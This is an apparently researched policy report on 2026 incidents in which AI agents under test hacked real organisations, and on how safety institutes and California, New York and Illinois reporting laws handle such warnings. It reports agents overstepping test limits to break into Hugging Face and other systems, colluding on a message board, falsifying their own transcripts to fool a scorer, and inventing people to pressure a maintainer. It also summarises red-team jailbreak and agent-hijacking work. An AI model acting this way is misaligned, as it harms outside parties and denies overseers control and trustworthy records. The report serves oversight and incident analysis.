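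OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. On 28 July, Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agents had first run code in that customer's system on 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. Modal told OpenAI that Modal's own platform had not been compromised.

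### Slow recognition, quick reaction

Recognising the problem took far longer than responding to it. The second alert, on 19 July, came about 54 days after the internal team's observation around 26 May and 22 days after the first alert, on 27 June. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the second alert and told the public about a day after finding the link.

Faster notification would therefore have helped very little. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it understood what had happened, so it would easily have met any reporting deadline counted from that moment, legally required or not. By then Hugging Face had already closed the hole and expelled the agents. A warning would have been most useful between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and the early hours of 11 July, but nobody at OpenAI knew then that there was anything to report.

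The 54-day count is open to challenge because the team may not have been able to understand in May what it was looking at. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that the data arrives too fast for staff to watch everything in real time. An agent leaving notes in a software store may not have stood out among so many odd results. The July agents also escaped through a different flaw, so fixing the one from May would not have been enough.

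The 22 days are harder to excuse, because a person had by then investigated and made a decision. But stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either. OpenAI did take the compromised store offline on 5 July, but it used the time this gave it to repair the software and get the tests running again, without working out why the agents kept attacking it. As a result, it lost control again within three days. OpenAI's later reforms address both mistakes with a presumption in favour of pausing and a list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

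Hugging Face recognised in under three days what OpenAI had failed to recognise in eight weeks. Part of the reason must be that nobody was supposed to be inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's staff were watching agents that the company had told to hack, in a test with safeguards deliberately reduced, so almost any suspicious action could easily be explained as part of the test. A test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour may therefore be one of the hardest places to notice behaviour that has gone beyond the test.

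Estimates of the delay also grew as more evidence came out. In July, Reuters' sources supported a gap of only "at least a week" between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation. OpenAI's own report later dated staff's first observation to May. Early figures for any AI incident are likely to be too low because investigators find the missed signs last.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

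Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their findings appeared on 26 August in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought the board's research into cheating would be widely useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

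The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

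The most important finding about warnings is how much evidence there was. Within a few hours on 8 July, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. The 27 June responders had needed to infer the agents' behaviour from network traffic, but now the agents were recording it in written reasoning that was often blunt about what they were doing. These records were in OpenAI's systems more than two days before Hugging Face lost any data, and a person or a monitor reading even a small sample should have seen that something was badly wrong.

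Some of the evidence was unreliable, however. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human readers. OpenAI maintains in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. But if agents can alter the transcripts investigators receive, anyone reconstructing who could have known what will need records the agents cannot access.

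The investigators could not settle whether OpenAI's staff should have acted sooner. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the company's investigation process and the earlier incidents from training, including the signs in May. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was far more impressed by their report than by OpenAI's, and complained that OpenAI had shown little self-reflection about its decision making and safety culture. That is a fair criticism of the public record, which includes an independent account of the agents'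 thinking in July but not of the staff's thinking on 27 June.

### Anthropic, the German website and the US government sites

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Axios reports that Meta also admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Axios does not say when either company's intrusions happened, who noticed them first or when the victims were told. Anthropic's disclosure date alone fits two explanations. The Hugging Face case may have led Anthropic to recheck its logs and find intrusions that nobody had recognised, in which case it was slow to recognise them but quick to report them, and the remedy is better monitoring. Or Anthropic may have known for some time and published once a competitor had done so,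 in which case the remedy is a duty to report.

The longest interval between a takeover and its publication was for a German website that AI agents took over in May 2026. The case became public in September, between 93 and 152 days later, depending on the exact dates. It is unclear from this timeline who noticed the takeover first, or whether the website's owner was warned before the public was. The takeover happened before the Hugging Face breach. Had it been reported publicly in June, other companies that host websites and data would have had a concrete reason to look for AI agents among their visitors.

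The US government case is milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several government websites in unexpected ways. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the agents had used public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no change to the SEC's systems.

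Here OpenAI found the activity itself, in a continuing review of its models' unexpected behaviour, and announced it publicly. If that review began only after OpenAI made the Hugging Face link on 20 July, the company had known of the government case for at most 67 days when it published. The activity could have gone unnoticed for much longer before that. A website's owner is unlikely to notice agents reading public pages, because ordinary visitors read the same pages all day. In such cases the developer may be the only party able to recognise what happened, and an agency will learn of it only if the developer looks through its old logs and decides to tell someone.

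## National AI safety institutes

Staff at AI safety institutes are among the few people outside the companies who work with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the closest ties to the large American developers.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of making sure that AI progress did not catch Britain or the world "off guard". UK AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to AI companies. It tests their most advanced models and tells them about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

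CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST. Its mandate from the US Department of Commerce includes evaluating models with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These two tasks can conflict, because a foreign regulator could use a candid public finding about an American model to justify a restriction.

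The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. According to a Commerce Department official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then the center had stopped publishing its research and had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its company agreements date from its time as CAISI.

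Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because people at the White House can act on a warning but may also have political reasons to keep it quiet.

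| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, with informal reporting to a White House office |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, judging by the Associated Press comparison | $10 million |
| Companies with announced partnerships | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
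| Publication in late 2026 | Frequent, including critical findings | Stopped |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### What the companies let them see

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

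Institutes need more than early access. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen when the public version's safeguards block the answers. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can use questions too sensitive to send to a company.

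In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI extensive access to test whether people could get round its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided prototypes of the safeguards, model variants without certain guardrails, and its internal policy on what counts as misuse. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working. The testers could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, which made it easier to work out why an attack had got past a monitor. Few companies would give this much access to a competitor, or to an official who might fine them for what they disclosed.

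UK AISI has also begun testing the monitors that companies use internally, and on 23 July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking them. This work is closer to the problem behind the Hugging Face breach than testing a finished model would be.

### From access to publication

The best documented cycle of testing and repair involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. CAISI's team first used early access to learn how the product was built, then attacked the released version in July 2025.

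During the testing, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. At first the team thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product would block an attack. It later got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking an AI agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

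CAISI reported the problem to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, so both the notification delay and the action delay were very short. However, users had been at risk since the day the product was released, before CAISI found the problem. OpenAI published its account on 12 September, about two months after the testing.

The kind of problem also partly explains the speed. Someone is responsible for a security hole in a product, there is usually a definite fix, and OpenAI had good reason to want it closed. UK AISI's work on biological safeguards took much longer. It started in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round of testing.

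UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during those months. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained the software that detects dangerous requests. The testers looked especially for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions. According to UK AISI's assessment, which OpenAI published, the testers could still find one that evaded the whole system towards the end, but by then this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

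OpenAI's account describes no disagreement over a finding, so it doesn't show what happens when a company rejects one. An institute whose finding is rejected can argue its case, tell other officials or publish. UK AISI does publish findings that are unfavourable to its partners. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day, but attributed the decision to its own researchers' concerns. The timing alone is weak evidence that the institute caused the delay.

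CAISI can no longer apply the same pressure, because it has stopped publishing. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The two institutes used to publish joint evaluations of American models before release, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their joint public evaluation in July 2026 was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

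Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so an institute can test it without the developer's permission. But if the institute finds something dangerous, a private report to the developer achieves much less than it would for a model that only the developer hosts, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. It may be more useful to alert those who have to defend against the model.

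### How long a test takes

For most of the major models of 2026, it is easier to establish that an institute tested them than how long the testing took. UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and found that it had improved significantly at multi-stage simulated cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. The institute's list of publications includes these results, but not when each company granted access or first heard the findings. Publication dates are a poor measure of speed, since an institute may have told the company its findings weeks earlier.

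The biological safeguards work took around three months and is the best available guide to how long a thorough collaboration takes. The US government has been planning for a shorter period. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it should give the government access up to 30 days before a release.

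Thirty days is enough for the government to find an obvious problem, and it could presumably continue testing afterwards. But it would miss the beginning of a long internal deployment. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If the government's 30 days had been counted back from the announcement, its access would have begun 12 days after the staff's. This delay matters if the danger is an agent misbehaving inside the company, because employees would be running the model before the government could test it.

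### When UK AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, UK AISI dealt with an incident in one of its own tests. The test began on 25 July and gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

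On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute declared a security incident and, within about an hour of the alert, had ended all the runs, isolated the machines involved and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

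A fuller review found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

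In the most serious case, the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because a person was vigilant. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying it had never before seen unprompted "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person".

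UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of a sealed environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended limits. Some agents misbehaved even when they had all the information they needed, so the mistake does not account for all of the misbehaviour.

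UK AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing its post. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the GitHub users the agents had dealt with. GitHub also suspended the account the agent created, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. UK AISI contacted the other affected parties too, although its post does not include the dates of any of these notices.

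OpenAI said it heard from UK AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and it published its own statement the next day. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement the same day OpenAI discovered it. UK AISI noticed its problem within three days, much faster than OpenAI noticed its own, but was slower to tell a company whose model was involved.

UK AISI had reasons for taking six days to tell OpenAI. It had already stopped the agents, it had 122 runs to examine, and OpenAI's model accounted for only two of the actions. A premature report might also have been wrong about which model had done what. But OpenAI supplies models to other outside testers, and an early warning that one of its models had misused internet access would have let it check those tests too. Another tester, the security firm Irregular, was having similar trouble and told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models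 had exploited a real website during a test that should have had no internet connection.

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it works with outside testers, including how they should notify it of incidents and escalate them. Governments and companies had spent years negotiating what an institute could see, but they were evidently less clear about what it should do when its own test went wrong.

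The institute had missed earlier signs as well. On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the organisation running the test and one of the human operators. These findings gave the institute reason to doubt that a model with open internet access would keep to its task, though neither indicated that an agent would try to deceive strangers. UK AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer models became more capable. Its alert came from general security monitoring, because the evaluation itself was not being monitored for this kind of behaviour.

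So even a specialist public body with no product to sell can overlook warning signs in its own hacking tests, as OpenAI's staff did in June. But UK AISI stopped the runs once it was alerted, before it had finished investigating.

The institute said it intended to have METR review the incident, though the two were still settling the scope. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts. UK AISI followed up on 1 October with an account of its security changes and on 23 October with an examination of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and in August it was introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

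### Who else in government hears

A company that warns an institute may also be warning other parts of the government. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Taskforce members regularly give feedback on CAISI's work, and evaluators from elsewhere in government can join its tests. An official at another agency may therefore learn of a problem while CAISI is still investigating it.

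The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes UK AISI's findings as feeding into "day‑to‑day engagement" with companies, national security partners and other countries. This describes normal practice but does not commit the institute to telling a particular department about a particular kind of finding, or to doing so by a deadline. NIST's announcement of the American agreements contains no such commitment either.

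The June 2026 executive order comes closer to a formal procedure. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA, NIST and White House officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They would use the results to decide which models the order's voluntary framework covers. These agencies should therefore learn about at least one kind of dangerous capability even if no one at CAISI thinks to tell them.

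Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do well on them. The case for withholding which agency receives a warning, and how soon, is weaker. Without those details, an employee deciding whether to trust the official channel cannot check where a report would go.

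### Institutes in other countries

Several other countries founded institutes between 2024 and early 2025, mostly by building on existing organisations. Japan placed its institute in a government agency for information technology, and South Korea placed its own in a state-funded electronics research institute. Singapore assigned the role to a university research centre. Canada's institute works largely through existing Canadian research bodies, and India planned a central hub with partner institutions. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and policy institutes that also represents the country in discussions abroad.

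National AI safety institutes were set up mainly to do research, work on standards and advise on testing, not to take reports from the public, so they may have no staff assigned to receive an outsider's warning. The same applies to CAISI, whose official role is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

The British and American institutes also have the advantage of existing relationships with the companies that build the leading models, which a new institute cannot easily copy. A smaller country may do better by borrowing their knowledge. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and evaluation methods with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June. An international network of institutes also compares testing methods. However, sharing methods does not entitle a country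 to confidential findings about a particular model.

### Expertise without authority

The case for taking a warning to an institute rests on the expertise of the people who will assess it. In 2024 UK AISI argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security knowledge in their tests. A company can measure whether its model answers difficult questions about biology, but government specialists may know better which answers would help an attacker. The ChatGPT Agent case also supports this argument, because CAISI found the attack only by combining ordinary software security with knowledge of how AI agents go wrong.

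An institute's lack of enforcement power also makes companies more willing to share information with it, just as NASA's makes American pilots more willing to report safety problems. If an institute could issue fines, companies would probably stop showing it their unfinished safeguards.

A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or quietly provide less access. In 2026 the more visible disruption came from the government's side, when CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing. Companies could also restrict access for good reasons. OpenAI's review of outside testing covers requests for internet access and for models with lowered safeguards, the conditions UK AISI had used in July. Some tightening is sensible after what happened, but a company with something to hide could impose the same limits and give the same explanation.

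The more serious weakness is that an institute's findings are not binding. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and both of OpenAI's examples from 2025 fit that description. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent and strengthen its safeguards while keeping its products on the market. A finding that a company should not release a model, or should stop training it, would be much harder for the company to accept. The repairs show that an institute can get a fault fixed, but they are weak evidence that it could stop a release.

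The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because UK AISI and CAISI also evaluate models and are neither. The argument is closer to the truth for an American reader trying to check a company's claims, because CAISI's findings are no longer available to read. UK AISI's reports fill some of the gap, but only for models it has been able to test and results it decides to publish.

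An institute is a good place for a company to take a worrying test result when there is some time before release. But it may be unable to stop an agent that is already attacking someone else's servers. UK AISI could stop the agents in its own incident only because they were running on its machines.

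## Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

Companies choose what to show an AI safety institute, but California's SB 53 has required them to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. All three laws target catastrophes, and it is uncertain whether they would cover even the Hugging Face breach.

### What SB 53 requires

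SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but in the text archived by AGORA, only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so.

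The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

- Interference with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone gets at them without permission, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- Catastrophic harm. A "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, comes true and does damage.
- Loss of control. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
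- Deception. A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

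The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the incident. That could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be Cal OES. Summaries of the law often omit this detail. CalMatters (2025), for example, described both deadlines as deadlines for reporting to the state. The law's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a company that has told the police must still report to Cal OES.

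The 24-hour rule applies only if one of the four kinds of incident has already occurred. Suppose a company discovers that its model is helping a customer prepare a nerve agent, and nobody has yet been hurt. The danger may be imminent, but unless the model has also deceived its developer, no critical safety incident has occurred and SB 53 does not require the company to notify anyone.

The law comes closest to requiring a capability warning in its rule on internal deployment. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, even if nothing harmful has happened. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing.

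A company that recognises a danger the day after sending a summary could therefore wait almost three months to report it. The summaries also cover only risks from internal use, so a finding about how customers might misuse a model can wait until the model is released. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind encourages companies to skip assessments or do them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk, and the state can seek a fine if the developer does not follow that framework, but the developer writes the framework itself.

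### The office that receives the reports

Cal OES is an emergency agency, better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the online portal where developers and members of the public can submit SB 53 reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

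Under a statute reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the center's usual job is to warn public bodies and private partners about cyberattacks, share threat information with the US Department of Homeland Security, and help organisations protect vulnerable infrastructure. It would know how to handle a warning that AI agents were attacking a water company, but a warning about a pathogen, or about a model that hides its actions from its developer, is further from its normal work.

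Governor Gavin Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme at the center in August 2026, but it is meant to find weaknesses in networks and respond to attacks, not to judge what AI companies report. A co-writer of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice, now works at Cal OES, which is a small sign that the office is gaining expertise.

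SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand documents or stop a model. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state-commissioned report that shaped the law, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its impact would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

### New York and Illinois

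*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes New York's RAISE Act as much like SB 53. However, the Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has more experience than Cal OES of examining private companies because it already supervises banks and insurers.

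Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find an incident that the company had missed or not disclosed, whereas California relies on the company, its employees or the public to report incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
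| Events to report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency |
| Notable rule | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 72 hours | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so New York's shorter deadline does not make any more events reportable.

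### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Arnold and Llerena worked through the definition in July, soon after OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible. Most of it plainly does not fit the incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

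The remaining category, deception, applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, one could still argue that they had simply used every available means to solve their task, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is stronger now, because METR and Redwood Research have since found that some agents falsified records, though they did so to fool the automatic scorer. The state could argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scorer is different from evading the systems meant to monitor or restrain the agents.

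The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met. Their reading seems better, because under KQED's a company could put almost anything its agents did beyond the law's reach by having them do it during a test.

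The hardest condition is that the incident show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and that a break-in with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. But the hundreds of agents involved worked together to carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are named in the definition of catastrophic risk. The same persistence could have been deadly if directed at a hospital network. SB 53 does not specify whether the increase should be measured against an earlier model, the developer's expectations or the general state of the technology, so careful lawyers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report.

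Cal OES decided that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later. In September the office told Mission Local that the state had never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the law's test for deception. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, listed only death, injury and damage above $1 billion as grounds for a report and omitted deception.

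Anthropic's three intrusions fit the definition even less well. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had found them by reviewing about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic had therefore been slow to recognise the intrusions rather than to admit them. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model was told in its prompt that it had no such connection. A model that attacks a real company because of such a mistake has not clearly deceived its developer. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models.

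### What the state can do with a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Members of the public cannot obtain the report through a records request, because the Legislature reasoned that publishing its details could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident.

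The summaries of internal risk have tighter protection. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states limit sharing like this, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security, and the federal government has far more of the relevant expertise. One good reason for the restriction is that a company may write more candidly if few people will read its summaries. But an emergency agency that cannot consult a specialist may not recognise when a summary is worrying.

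From 2027, Cal OES must send annual reports to the Legislature and the Governor. The reports will be anonymised, so lawmakers may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model it was.

### California's record so far

Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received or what it did with them, so nobody outside the agency can calculate its action delay. Its portal page gives no figures, and the state's online register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates but no filed reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". It may be that no incident has qualified, that companies have failed to report, or that Cal OES has handled some reports privately.

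There is also no public case against a company for failing to report an incident. The known allegations under SB 53 concern safety frameworks. When a watchdog complained in February about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that its framework required the disputed safeguards only for models able to act autonomously over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. Fortune noted that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

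The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Bonta had sued the company, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

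The heading of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute, so SB 53 may still become part of the case. But Bonta did not need a report to Cal OES to act, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the breach public. If neither company had disclosed it, SB 53 as Cal OES reads it would not have brought the breach to the state's attention.

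### How narrow the trigger should be

To address opponents' concerns, California's lawmakers limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, cut the law's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

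There is a reasonable case for a narrow trigger. Companies can usually tell whether somebody has been injured, and a broader duty could overwhelm the agency with reports of minor misbehaviour. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and if companies had to report every attempt, Cal OES would soon have thousands of unread reports.

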